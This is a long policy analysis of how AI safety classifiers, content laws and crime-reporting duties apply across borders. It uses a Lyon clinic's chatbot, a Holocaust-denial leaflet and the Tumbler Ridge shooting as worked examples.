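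Ordinary updates raise the same problem. Providers retrain classifiers often, and each new version is a different program that the customer's software has to accept. If it accepts every version automatically, attestation protects the customer much less, but if a person has to approve each one, the check falls behind the attackers. Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's work on this, lists software updates, appeals and incidents as challenges in the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*. Appeals are difficult because nobody at the provider can look at the prompt to see whether the classifier got it wrong.

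### Checks that the deployer runs at home

A deployer can also run its own check before the prompt leaves the country. The simplest way is to buy one from its cloud provider, but the stronger checks may come with conditions on where they run. AWS, for example, offers its Guardrails filters in two tiers. The Classic tier handles English, French and Spanish. The Standard tier is more accurate and covers more than 60 languages, but customers must let AWS run the filters across regions.

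This matters little for the Lyon firm, since a filter that runs in Frankfurt or Stockholm is still inside the EU. It is a much bigger problem for an Indian company that has to process certain data in India. Asia counts as one geography, so the Standard tier could send Hindi prompts to another country, and the Classic tier does not handle Hindi.

The firm can avoid the condition by downloading a classifier's weights and running it on its own server in Lyon. Meta, Google, Alibaba and OpenAI have all published such classifiers. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, from 2025, covers 119 languages and dialects, and its smallest version can run on one modest server. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, from the same year, takes a policy written by the deployer, so the firm could state that clinic staff may ask about toxic doses. OpenAI cautioned that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can still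 do better.

A safety classifier may support a language without being accurate in it. In Meta's 2024 tests, its Llama Guard 3 classifier did about as well in French as in English but noticeably worse in Thai. A French clinic that downloads the model is therefore likely to get more accurate results than a Thai clinic that downloads the same one. General test scores are not a reliable guide for either clinic, because few such tests consist of questions from medical staff.

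Even a good classifier produces mostly false alarms when misuse is rare. Suppose the firm's clinics send 100,000 prompts a month and 20 are real misuse. A classifier that catches 90% of the misuse and wrongly flags 2% of everything else would raise 18 correct flags and about 2,000 false ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be right. Reviewing every flag at two minutes each would take almost 70 hours a month. The firm could raise the threshold, which would miss more misuse, or ask for human review only when one user gets several flags.

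The deployer can count flags per user better than the provider can. The American provider sees one account for hundreds of clinics, while the deployer knows which worker typed each prompt. The deployer could compare a month of one worker's requests without sending anything abroad, but it could not see the same person's attempts through another company's assistant.

If the firm sends the prompt on to a closed model, the provider still runs its own checks and keeps its own records. A local check lets the firm stop a harmful prompt, or remove a patient's name, before anything crosses a border. Removing the name would take away much of the privacy risk in most prompts. The American classifier would lose very little information, because the question about the tablets would remain intact.

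## Which country's content rules must a safety check apply?

Sending the Lyon prompt to Virginia changes which data laws apply to it but barely changes what the classifier has to block, because most content and AI laws apply according to where a service's users are, wherever its computers are. The user's country matters much more for speech than for fraud, malicious software and sexual images of children, which are crimes almost everywhere.

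Suppose someone asks a chatbot to write a leaflet in German, arguing that the Holocaust never happened, and plans to hand it out. Section 130 of the German criminal code punishes public Holocaust denial with up to five years in prison, and it also covers producing such material in order to distribute it. In the United States, the First Amendment protects the leaflet. The same machine could process this request from a user in Berlin and a user in Ohio.

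### Five laws and where they apply

These laws mostly make a company answer for what its service produces or spreads, and leave it to work out how to check.

| Law | Where it applies | Who carries the duty |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Systems and models on the EU market, deployers in the EU, and cases "where the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union" | Providers and deployers |
| EU Digital Services Act (DSA) | Online services "offered to recipients" in the EU | The platform or search engine |
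| UK Online Safety Act | Services with "links with the United Kingdom" | The company that provides the service |
| Australia's online safety codes and standards | Services, to the extent that people in Australia use them | The company that provides the service, and sites that distribute models |
| China's interim measures on generative AI (August 2023) | Services for the public in mainland China | Whoever provides the service, including through an API |

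The AI Act has the widest reach, because the output alone can bring a company under it. As worded in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope*, the Act might cover an American consultancy that uses a model in Ohio to write a report for a bank in Paris. *Article 2 Scope*, a separate online edition that includes the July 2026 amendment, has the same wording. But the Act is mostly about managing risk. Only its short list of forbidden practices works like a content rule, and the Act has no rule against the leaflet. The newest ban, on tools that make sexual images of real people without their consent, took effect in the first week of December 2026, so it is too early for cases.

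The DSA, the EU's law on online platforms and search engines, defines illegal content by EU law and each member state's law, so the leaflet is illegal content in Germany. According to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *A Primer on Cross-Border Speech Regulation and the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2025), by Daphne Keller, a former Google lawyer, the DSA covers a foreign company only if it has a "substantial connection" to the EU, such as a significant number of users there or marketing aimed at them. A company does not qualify just because Europeans can open its website.

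Chatbots fit the DSA awkwardly because the law deals with services that carry or find other people's words. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, a category for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. According to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet extra duties, including assessing and reducing the risk that the service spreads illegal content.

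The designation rests on ChatGPT's 159.1 million search users in the EU. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that it is unclear whether the designation covers answers ChatGPT writes without searching the web. They see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system", which OpenAI would have to include in its risk assessment. If that argument failed, the extra duties might cover the leaflet if ChatGPT searched for sources, but not if it wrote the leaflet without searching.

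The Commission has to answer a similar question about Grok, xAI's chatbot, which is built into the social network X. In late 2025 and early 2026, people used Grok to make sexual images from photographs of real people. At least 23,000 of the images showed children. Vergnolle (2026) writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that X's three annual risk reports under the DSA had not mentioned Grok. She argues that X should have assessed Grok because it is either part of X or a related system. The Commission opened its investigation on 26 January 2026 and had not reached a decision by 3 December.

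Britain's test depends on people too. The *Online Safety Act 2023* (2023) covers a service with a significant number of British users, one aimed at them, or one that people in Britain can use and that poses a material risk of significant harm to them. The test does not mention servers. However, the Act applies only to certain kinds of service. Ofcom (2026), the British communications regulator, explained in February that the Act does not cover a chatbot that talks only to its own user, does not search the web and cannot produce pornography.

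Ofcom could therefore investigate X, where users shared Grok's images with each other, but could not investigate the standalone Grok service for creating illegal images. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) was still open in October, when it narrowed the inquiry to illegal content. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Ofcom's *Investigation into Novi Ltd’s compliance* (2026) concerns age checks for pornography on joi.com, an AI companion site.

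The Crime and Policing Act 2026 gave the British government the power to bring more chatbots under the online safety rules. On 8 December it opened a seven-week consultation on how to use that power, according to DCMS's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026).

In Australia, an industry standard in force since December 2024 covers AI services with a high risk of producing material such as sexual images of children. Codes that took effect in March 2026 also require some chatbots to keep sexual and self-harm content away from children. The regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, has used the rules against companies abroad. In November 2025, a British company behind several "nudify" services cut off Australian users after a formal warning, but it did not have to close the services for everyone else.

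China's measures come closest to prescribing the check itself. A provider has to prevent banned content, which includes material that the government considers a threat to state power or national unity. Under a 2024 technical standard, the provider needs at least 500 test questions that the model should refuse, and the model has to refuse at least 95% of them. The provider also needs at least 500 questions that the model should answer, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of those.

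The measures do not apply to a company that offers nothing to the public in mainland China. A model that ran in Shanghai only for French users would not be covered, but Chinese data and security law would still apply. If a foreign service available in China breaks the rules, the authorities can have it blocked. Regulators have also acted against local intermediaries. In Chongqing in 2024, for example, they acted against companies that offered access to ChatGPT without the required filing.

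### The home-country rule inside the EU

A company established in one EU country answers mainly to that country's authorities for the online services it sells in the others. This country-of-origin principle comes from the E-Commerce Directive of 2000 and spares small companies from dealing with 27 regulators. If the Lyon firm sold its assistant to clinics in Munich, Germany generally could not subject the firm to separate German rules for online content.

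Another member state may still act against a particular service, for instance to prosecute crimes or fight incitement to hatred. It normally has to notify the Commission and ask the home country to act first. In 2023 the Court of Justice interpreted this exception narrowly, after Austria tried to apply its law on handling illegal content to Google, Meta and TikTok, whose European companies are in Ireland. The Court held that the exception does not let a country impose general obligations on a category of services established elsewhere in the EU.

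So Germany probably could not require every chatbot established in Ireland to run a German classifier, but it could still act against one service over one kind of leaflet. The DSA similarly leaves Ireland to supervise the ordinary duties of companies established there, while the Commission supervises the extra duties of the very large services. A leaflet that is illegal in Germany remains illegal there even if the supervisor is in Dublin.

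The principle protects only companies established in the EU. It did not protect xAI in September 2025, when a Hamburg court ordered the company to stop Grok from repeating a false claim about how the German campaign group Campact was funded. Under the DSA, if a company has no EU establishment, the member state where it has appointed a legal representative supervises it. If it has not appointed one, any member state may act.

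### Whether a data centre is enough

Suppose an American provider with no European customers rents computers in Frankfurt to process Americans' prompts when its Virginia data centers are full. Under the E-Commerce Directive, having technical equipment in a country does not in itself make a provider established there. The DSA applies only if the provider has an establishment or users in the EU, and this one has neither. Renting the computers would therefore probably not bring the provider under European content law.

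Other kinds of law come closer to making the computer decisive:

- **Data protection.** The EU's 1995 directive applied to foreign companies that used equipment in a member state to process personal data. The GDPR dropped that test, though whoever runs the Frankfurt servers can still have a processor's duties. India's 2023 privacy act covers processing inside India, apart from the outsourcing exemption.
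- **AI safety.** New York's RAISE Act concerns severe harms from the most powerful models. As the legislature passed it in June 2025, it covered models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. A model in a Buffalo data centre that answered only Texans would seem to qualify. The act requires a safety plan, however, and does not say which leaflets a model may write.
- **Criminal law.** A person who knowingly stores sexual images of children on a disk in Frankfurt can commit a crime in Germany, wherever the images came from. A safety record can contain such images, so its location matters even where the location of inference does not.

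A provider's data centre in a country also makes that country's law easier to enforce, because a court there could seize it. In *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a House of Lords committee, Ofcom's head of online safety says that recovering fines from overseas sites with no British assets can be particularly hard (Griffiths, 2026). He also asks for stronger powers over sites that block British users during an investigation but could easily let them back in.

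### Orders to block worldwide

If a law protects people in one country, a company can usually comply by geo-blocking, which means withholding the material only from users who appear to be there. A case from 2000 did much to establish the practice. LICRA, a French anti-racist group, sued Yahoo because people in France could see Nazi memorabilia on its American auction site. Yahoo argued that it couldn't tell which users were in France. Experts appointed by the Paris court estimated that internet addresses could identify about 70% of them, and the court ordered Yahoo to keep users in France away from the auctions.

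Yahoo then asked an American court to declare the order unenforceable. It won in 2001, but an appeals court threw the case out in 2006. By then the dispute mattered much less in practice, because Yahoo had banned most Nazi items from its auctions for users everywhere.

In 2019, the EU Court of Justice ruled in two cases on the worldwide removal of online content. In Google v CNIL, the French data protection regulator wanted Google to remove certain search results in every country, based on Europeans' right to have some links about them taken down. The Court held that EU law did not require this, but it expected Google to prevent or seriously discourage people in the EU from reaching the links through foreign versions of the site. In Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook, an Austrian politician wanted Facebook to remove a post that called her a "corrupt oaf". The Court held that EU law did not stop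 a national court from ordering removal worldwide, within the limits of international law.

EU law therefore neither requires nor forbids worldwide orders, so national courts decide whether to issue them. According to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society article, the Austrian courts are not known to have ultimately issued one in the Facebook case. The article describes such orders as rare, mostly because judges do not want foreign courts to regulate speech in the judges' own countries. The most prominent recent ones come from Brazil.

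In 2017, Canada's Supreme Court upheld an order requiring Google to remove search results worldwide in a trade-secrets case, Google v Equustek. Google could ask for the order to be changed if obeying it would mean breaking another country's law. It then obtained a US ruling that American law did not oblige it to remove the results. A Canadian court still refused to change the order, because American law did not forbid removing them either. The same distinction between what a law permits and what it requires settles much of the leaflet case.

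In 2024 Australia tried and failed to make X hide posts worldwide. After a man stabbed a bishop during a church service in Sydney, the eSafety Commissioner ordered X to remove posts that linked to the footage. X blocked them in Australia, but people there could still see them through a VPN, which makes a user appear to be in another country. The Commissioner asked the Federal Court to have the posts hidden from everyone, but in May the judge refused to extend a temporary order that required this. He thought that blocking the posts in Australia was probably all the statute required, and that a worldwide order would conflict with the "comity of nations". The Commissioner dropped the case the next month, so there was no final ruling.

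All of these cases were about existing posts or links, which a company can find and hide. A chatbot writes a new text each time, so an order against it would have to describe a kind of answer. The Facebook judgment is a partial model, because the Court allowed orders that also cover posts with essentially the same message, provided that the company doesn't have to assess for itself which posts qualify. It would be hard to keep a classifier within that limit, because deciding whether a newly written leaflet carries the same message as a banned one is an assessment. A historian quoting a denier to refute him, for example, might use many of the same words.

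### The American objection

American critics say that European rules reach American users in practice. In a July staff report, the House Judiciary Committee (2025), which has a Republican majority, called the DSA a censorship tool and disputed that it applies only to Europe. Its *The Foreign Censorship Threat, Part II* (2026) followed in February and drew on documents the committee had subpoenaed from technology companies.

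In August 2025, Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the FTC, wrote to technology companies, including Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft, to warn that censoring Americans to comply with a foreign power's laws or expected demands could breach Section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. He argued that Americans do not expect a foreign government's rules to limit what they can say, so a company that applies those rules without prominently disclosing it may be deceiving them. He also argued that applying foreign rules to people outside the foreign country may be unfair in itself.

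Ferguson was particularly concerned about companies that simplify their work by using one policy everywhere, "even when the foreign government's requests do not technically require that". This concern applies to safety checks because training and maintaining one classifier for all customers is cheaper than doing so for each country. If a provider added Holocaust denial to its only classifier because of German law, it would also refuse such requests from users in Ohio.

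European officials have responded to a somewhat different point. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, wrote to the committee's chairman, Jim Jordan, that the DSA applies only to services provided within the EU and "does not have extraterritorial jurisdiction in the United States", according to LaPresse's *Digital, EU at US Congress* (2025). When the second report appeared, a Commission spokesman called its allegations "Pure nonsense. Completely unfounded", SpaceDaily reported.

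Virkkunen is right about the DSA's text. Even within Europe, the DSA says the territorial scope of removal orders should not exceed what is strictly necessary, and the Commission's general rule is that content illegal in one member state should be removed only there. But Ferguson was writing about commercial incentives, and Keller accepts that these are real. She says that large platforms' speech rules are almost always global because one system is cheaper and less prone to error. She replies that this is the companies' business choice, as it was when they applied American standards abroad. For instance, platforms still often apply American copyright law worldwide.

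Ferguson's legal theory is untested. IAPP's *A view from DC* described his use of Section 5 against censorship as novel. His deception claim is the stronger one, though a provider can largely answer it by publishing its rules and the reasons for them. His unfairness claim is weaker because American courts treat a company's decisions about what to publish as its own protected speech. In Zhang v. Baidu (2014), a court held that a Chinese search engine had a First Amendment right to leave out pro-democracy websites, even though the plaintiffs said it did so for the Chinese government. AI companies would presumably argue that a model's refusal deserves the same protection, but whether courts would agree is less certain.

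The dispute has since moved into the European courts. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for breaking the DSA's transparency rules, and the US government has announced that it will join X's challenge to the fine, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*. The case is not about illegal speech, so it may not settle how far the content rules reach.

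### The leaflet in Berlin and in Ohio

German and American law can both be obeyed in most versions of the leaflet request.

| Who asks, and where the model runs | German law | American law | Can the provider obey both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| User in Berlin, model in Virginia | Forbids the leaflet | Allows the provider to refuse | Yes, by refusing |
| User in Ohio, model in Virginia | Does not apply | Allows the provider to write it or refuse | Yes, either way |
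| User in Ohio, model in Frankfurt | Very probably does not apply if the text only goes back to Ohio | Allows either | Yes, either way |
| User in Ohio who will hand it out in Munich | Forbids handing it out, and possibly knowing help | Allows either | Yes, by refusing |
| Anyone, after a German order to refuse worldwide | Requires refusal everywhere | Courts would probably not enforce the order; the FTC might object to obeying it | Doubtful |

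Refusing often works because the First Amendment limits the government and does not oblige a company to write anything. A provider could therefore refuse to write the leaflet everywhere without breaking either country's speech law, unless Ferguson's theory succeeds. The two laws would conflict only if one country required an answer that the other forbade, and governments seldom require a chatbot to write something. Conflicts over data are more common, because an American warrant can require a provider to hand over a record that European law protects.

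Giving each user exactly what their own law allows is harder. The operator of a chatbot that people use directly can estimate their country from their IP address, unless they use a VPN. A model provider that sells through other companies may see only the address of the deployer's server. If the Lyon firm sold a writing assistant in Munich and Zurich, the American company would receive both customers' prompts from the same machine in France. The firm would have to tell the American company each user's country or run the German check itself, perhaps with a classifier that takes a written policy.

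Cross-region routing creates the case in the third row. Holocaust denial is a crime in Germany when somebody spreads it publicly or prepares it for distribution, but text held for a few seconds in the memory of a Frankfurt machine before returning to Ohio has no German audience. In 2000 Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied German law to denial that Fredrick Töben had published on an Australian website, but people in Germany could read that site. Since 2021 the criminal code has also covered Germans and German residents who publish such material from abroad for people in Germany to see. A German student in Ohio who posted the finished leaflet online could therefore face prosecution in Germany, while an American classmate who posted it probably would not.

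The answer in the fourth row depends on what the user says. If the prompt mentions Munich, the provider can hardly claim not to know where the leaflet is going, and it would be safer to refuse. If the prompt doesn't mention it, a classifier can use only the language, which is weak evidence of the destination because many people in Ohio can write German.

In the last row, an American court would be unlikely to make the provider obey the German order. The federal SPEECH Act bars American courts from enforcing foreign defamation judgments that fall short of First Amendment standards. Refusing would be much riskier for a provider with a German office and German customers, because a German court could fine it there.

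## Which authorities are told when a check finds a suspected crime?

Flagged text or images can also reach the police without a warrant when the provider reports them. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI received just under 800 government requests for user data and sent 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for child abuse, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. American law requires those reports, but companies often decide for themselves whether to tell the police about a threat to kill somebody, and which police force to tell.

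### The American duty to report child abuse

Under the U.S. Code's *Reporting requirements of providers*, a provider must report apparent sexual images of children "as soon as reasonably possible after obtaining actual knowledge" of them. Reports go to the CyberTipline, run by the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). Since 2024 the duty has also covered child sex trafficking and attempts to entice children online. A large company that knowingly fails to report can be fined up to $850,000 the first time and $1 million after that. The law does not require companies to scan for such material, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §2258A*, so a company that does not scan would have little to report.

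OpenAI scans images and files when a customer submits them to its API and keeps flagged images for review even under zero data retention, an exception that OpenAI links to its legal duty to report. Once it files a report, the law treats that as a request to preserve the material for a year. The exception doesn't cover ordinary text. If someone typed out a plan to entice a child under zero retention, OpenAI might never have the "actual knowledge" that triggers the duty to report, because no employee could read the prompt. OpenAI makes zero-retention customers responsible for any reporting duties of their own, which in the running example would fall on the French firm.

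NCMEC received 21.3 million reports in 2025, and 77% involved users outside the United States, according to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*. It passes those reports to police partners in 170 countries and territories, and Interpol helps with some other countries. US law lets NCMEC share reports with foreign police that the US Attorney General has designated, or that work with the FBI, American immigration investigators or Interpol on such crimes.

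If a reviewer decided that a photograph uploaded in Lyon was illegal, the report would go first to NCMEC in the United States and then, probably, to the French police. That depends on NCMEC knowing where the photograph came from. The law lets the provider decide whether to include the user's location, and more than 10% of the industry's reports in 2025 did not show where the offence took place. Firms whose reports mostly lacked this information included xAI and Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, though NCMEC says xAI's reports improved in early 2026. If the provider sees only the deployer's server, a picture from the French firm's customer in Zurich could send French police to Lyon.

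### A million reports without a suspect

NCMEC counted about 1.5 million reports in 2025 with some connection to generative AI. About 1.1 million of them came from Amazon, which had scanned images and videos from the public web before using them to train its models, so most of the total does not reflect abuse by chatbot users. Amazon's reports did not identify any user. The company had told NCMEC in 2024 that they would not contain enough information to act on, according to the statement in Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*.

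Amazon reported 1,098,047 files, then reviewed them and found that 99.6% were false positives. It confirmed 4,376 and retracted the rest.

NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) breaks down the reports that remain without Amazon's:

| What the report involved | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Using AI tools to alter abuse files, without a written prompt | More than 145,000 |
| Some AI connection, with too little information to say what | More than 133,000 |
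| Trying to generate abuse images from uploads and prompts | More than 30,000 |
| Abuse images found in training data | More than 12,000 |
| Generating or possessing AI-made abuse images | More than 7,000 |
| Other uses, such as grooming by chat | About 3,000 |

These figures need careful interpretation because companies tick the "Generative AI" box on NCMEC's form for different reasons, as Pfefferkorn points out in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*. The roughly 182,000 reports about people who made, altered or possessed such images, or tried to, give a better estimate of what users did.

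Amazon's false alarms probably harmed nobody, since the reports identified no one. A similar error rate on customers' uploads could harm innocent people. Clinics photograph children's injuries and rashes for good reasons, and in 2021 Google reported a father in San Francisco who had photographed his son's infection for a doctor. The police cleared him, but Google did not restore his account.

### Europe's exception for private messages

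The EU's ePrivacy Directive protects the confidentiality of communications, and since December 2020 it has covered messaging apps, webmail and internet calls. Companies that scanned private messages for child abuse would have had to stop, so the EU passed a temporary exception that let them continue voluntarily. After one extension, the exception was due to end on 3 April 2026.

The exception lapsed on that date. In March the Parliament had rejected a further extension by 311 votes to 228, according to the European Parliament's *Child sexual abuse online* (2026). For almost four months, no specific EU rule allowed the scanning. The Council adopted a replacement on 23 July, according to the Council of the European Union's *Voting result* (2026). France complained that the new text excludes encrypted messages too broadly, but voted for it so that reports could resume. The new rules last until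 3 April 2028, according to CADE's *EU extends interim rules for voluntary detection of online child sexual abuse*, while the EU negotiates a permanent law that the Commission proposed in 2022.

The exception almost certainly never covered ordinary chatbots, and they did not need it. The new regulation, the European Parliament and Council's *temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026), applies only to "interpersonal" services, which EU telecoms law defines as services for exchanges between people, and someone typing to a model is not writing to another person. OpenAI's scanning therefore falls under the GDPR, and neither the lapse in April nor the new rules in July changed that. An assistant that reads a group chat inside a messaging app would be harder to classify.

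The regulation is still a useful comparison because it sets conditions that American law lacks. A person must confirm any previously unidentified material or suspected grooming before the company reports it, a condition Amazon's million reports would not have met. The company may store the data for at most 12 months, must give users a way to complain, and must publish its error rates, its legal ground for any transfer outside the EU and the names of the organisations it reports to. Software that scans text must look only for patterns and must be unable to work out what the message is about. A chatbot's safety classifier assesses what the text is about, so providers would have great difficulty complying if the EU extended these conditions to them.

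### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, shot dead two family members at home and six people at the local secondary school, then died by suicide. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, described the case in a letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister. An automated system detected the account in June 2025 and sent it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether it broke the usage policy and whether to tell the police. OpenAI closed the account but did not see "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for telling the police. The attacker then opened a second account. OpenAI has a system for catching banned users who return, but it found this account only after the police had released the attacker's name.

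The conversations involved gun violence. McIntyre (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* that, according to the victims' families, two of the employees who reviewed the conversations believed the threat was credible and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. No court has tested that claim. iNFOnews.ca reported that the Canadian police have confirmed that OpenAI contacted them only after the shootings.

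Canadian ministers met OpenAI on 24 February and were disappointed by the lack of "concrete changes", according to BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*. The justice minister threatened legislation. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that in March, Solomon asked OpenAI to reconsider whether to refer each message it had flagged in the past year to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police.

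In O'Leary's letter, OpenAI committed to setting up a direct contact with Canadian police, getting better at finding banned users who return, and reviewing the thresholds at which its software flags possible violence. It had also loosened its referral criteria, so a user no longer has to mention the target, means and timing of an attack before OpenAI will tell the police. Under the new criteria, it would have referred the account.

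O'Leary said OpenAI had started revising the criteria "several months ago", so the looser rule may well have existed before the shooting. If so, nobody had applied it to accounts that the company had already banned. Solomon's request for a second look therefore addressed the problem better than the promise of a new contact did, since the problem in June 2025 was not that OpenAI had nobody to call.

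*Our commitment to community safety* describes OpenAI's policy since April. The company investigates serious cases further using structured criteria, consults mental health experts on difficult ones, and notifies police of an "imminent and credible" risk to others. The wording is nearly the same as in 2025, but OpenAI has changed how much evidence it needs before it considers a risk imminent and credible, and outsiders cannot see that threshold.

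There is little settled law on when an AI company must warn the police. OpenAI faces 41 lawsuits in a federal court in California, including one from British Columbia, which hired California lawyers to sue the company in its home state. The plaintiffs compare ChatGPT to a therapist, because California requires psychotherapists to protect people whom their patients threaten. In November OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss all the cases, arguing that it is not a licensed therapist, that it had no duty to warn the police, and that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots.

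The parties also disagree about where the decision took place. OpenAI had argued that British Columbia was the better place for the lawsuits. The individual plaintiffs replied that nearly everyone who reviewed the account worked in California, and that some families could recover very little under the province's rules. British Columbia's attorney general says OpenAI refused to give the province the chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). OpenAI is also challenging an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents (The Canadian Press, 2026, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order*).

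Canada's government responded in June with Bill C-34. The bill would make chatbot companies reduce the risk of harmful content and have crisis protocols for self-harm, suicide and violence, according to The Canadian Press' *Parliament to address AI safety* (2026). British Columbia's attorney general also wants changes to the Criminal Code, but Robert Diab, a law professor quoted in the same article, thinks the existing offences and the bill are enough. The bill was still before a parliamentary committee in early December, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026).

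### Article 18 of the Digital Services Act

When a hosting service becomes aware of information that raises a suspicion of a crime threatening someone's life or safety, Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires it to promptly tell the police or courts of the member state concerned. The duty covers past, ongoing and likely future crimes. If the service cannot identify the state concerned, it must inform Europol or the authorities of the member state where it is established or has its legal representative.

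This threshold is much lower than OpenAI's because it requires only a "suspicion" of a "likely" crime, not a credible and imminent risk. If the Tumbler Ridge account had belonged to someone in France and two reviewers had thought the threat was real, OpenAI would have struggled to argue that it had no suspicion.

Article 18 applies only to hosting services, which store information for users at their request. It is unsettled whether a chatbot is one. The Commission's designation of ChatGPT as a search engine does not settle this, and neither do OpenAI's annual DSA transparency reports, because other kinds of service must publish them too.

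A chatbot is best read as a hosting service for some of what it holds. ChatGPT saves conversations and uploaded files so users can return to them, which looks like hosting, at least for the text and files that users supply. The model's own answers fit the definition of hosting less well, and a safety log does not fit it because the company keeps the log for its own use. A provider that stores nothing under zero data retention is probably outside Article 18, so a customer's privacy setting could determine whether the provider has to report a planned murder.

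The duty also applies only if the provider is aware of the suspected crime. A classifier's score alone probably doesn't make it aware, though a reviewer reading the text would. The DSA does not require general monitoring, and its preamble states that it provides no legal basis for profiling users to identify possible crimes.

### Who would report the Lyon prompt?

Nobody should report the original question about the tablets. Attempting suicide is not a crime in France, so Article 18 does not apply. OpenAI's rule on telling the police does not apply either, because it concerns harm to others.

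Suppose instead that the worker adds that the patient's husband crushed the tablets into her food. A classifier in Virginia flags the text for violence, and a reviewer in Sydney reads it. The reviewer's employer would follow its own policy, under which the response depends on whether the danger is imminent. That is debatable because the poisoning has already happened but the husband may try again, though the timing would not matter under Article 18.

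However, the American company may not be the host. The French firm has a stronger claim to be the host because it stores the clinics' conversations for them. Article 18 has no exemption for small firms, so a developer in Lyon who opens the alert might have a legal duty that the trained reviewer in Sydney lacks. French medical secrecy complicates any report, but the clinic is better placed than either company to make one, because its staff are with the patient and can call the French police themselves, within the limits of that secrecy.

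| What the check finds | Who would decide | Threshold | Who hears first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question about a toxic dose | Nobody | None applies | Nobody |
| Photograph that a reviewer takes for child abuse | The American provider | Actual knowledge, under US law | NCMEC, then probably French police |
| Husband suspected of poisoning | The French firm, if it is the host | Suspicion, under the DSA | French police |
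| The same text, if only the American provider reads it | The provider | Its own policy, unless it is a host | Whichever police it chooses |

The arrangement in the last row is the least satisfactory. The provider's reviewer would apply a company rule from California to a suspected crime in France, and might not know whom to call. After Tumbler Ridge, Canada obtained a direct contact for its police, but no general system gives every country one.

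### When the report is the danger

Canada asked for a direct contact, looser criteria and a second look at a year of flagged messages. These are reasonable requests from a democracy after a massacre, but an authoritarian government could make the same requests after an attack and then press the company to treat opposition to the government as a sign of violence. In 2023 Russia's Supreme Court banned the "international LGBT movement" as extremist, so a report about "extremism" there could be about a person's sexuality or gender identity.

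Reports of child abuse images carry a smaller risk of this kind, because nearly every country punishes that crime. But American law covers images of anyone under 18, including those that teenagers take of themselves. The new EU regulation expressly leaves consensual teenage relationships to national policy. A report about the private pictures of two 17-year-old boys would reveal to the police that they are a couple, and more than 60 countries punish gay sex. NCMEC has partners in 170 countries and territories, and such a couple would almost certainly be unsafe in some of them. The U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* (2022) lets the US Attorney General designate foreign agencies and set conditions on forwarding reports to them.

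There seems to be no documented case in which an AI company's report led to someone being prosecuted for their identity or lawful speech. The risk comes from how reports are passed on, and secrecy around police files would make such a case hard to discover.

### One threshold or many

With a single worldwide threshold for reporting, reviewers can apply one rule to a queue that mixes prompts from many countries, and users can know in advance what would lead a company to report them. A company that tells the police only about serious danger to life and about child abuse can also refuse a government that wants the names of dissidents by pointing out that it applies the same rule everywhere. That refusal becomes harder to defend once the company adopts special criteria for one country.

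Supporters of local thresholds can point to Tumbler Ridge, where a single rule written by the company failed to bring in the police. CIPPIC, a Canadian technology law clinic, argues that the deeper failure was Parliament's, because it had set no clear rules for what AI companies must do when their systems detect danger. In *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, Owen and Hayes similarly want consumer chatbots brought under Canadian law. A legislature can weigh privacy against public safety, and voters can remove it if they dislike the result. Local conditions matter too, since the same angry message may be more dangerous where guns are easy to get.

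Legal duties can also produce too many reports. The Epoch Times' *Bill C-34's AI provisions* argues that unclear duties and penalties of up to 3% of worldwide revenue would distort how companies behave. A company that can be fined for staying silent but rarely for a mistaken report will report more, and the police will have to sort through the extra reports. This already happens on a large scale in child abuse reporting, where 4.5 million of 2025's reports were classed as "informational" because they lacked enough detail to act on or contained images that had gone viral.

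The two positions are fairly easy to reconcile, because one concerns what to report and the other concerns whom to tell. The threshold for reporting can be nearly the same everywhere, namely a real risk to somebody's life or the sexual abuse of a child. Countries with independent courts could lower the evidence required, as the EU has done with "suspicion", but no country should be able to add new kinds of offence, such as insulting the state. Whom to tell has to be decided locally, and sometimes it should be a hospital, a family member or a foreign police force instead of the local police.

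This rule would require companies to judge which governments they trust with a user's name, and they will resist making those judgements public. They already make them whenever a reviewer decides whether to contact the authorities.

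## Should moderation standards follow the user, the deployer or the computer?

Most content laws apply where a service's users are, but they leave gaps, and a provider has to fill them. When a French firm's assistant answers a user in Zurich from a computer in Sydney, somebody must already have decided whose idea of harmful text the classifier enforces. There are four main candidates:

- User's place: the check applies the standard of the country where the person typing is at that moment.
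- Deployer's place: the check applies the standard of the country where the organisation offering the product has its seat, wherever its users are.
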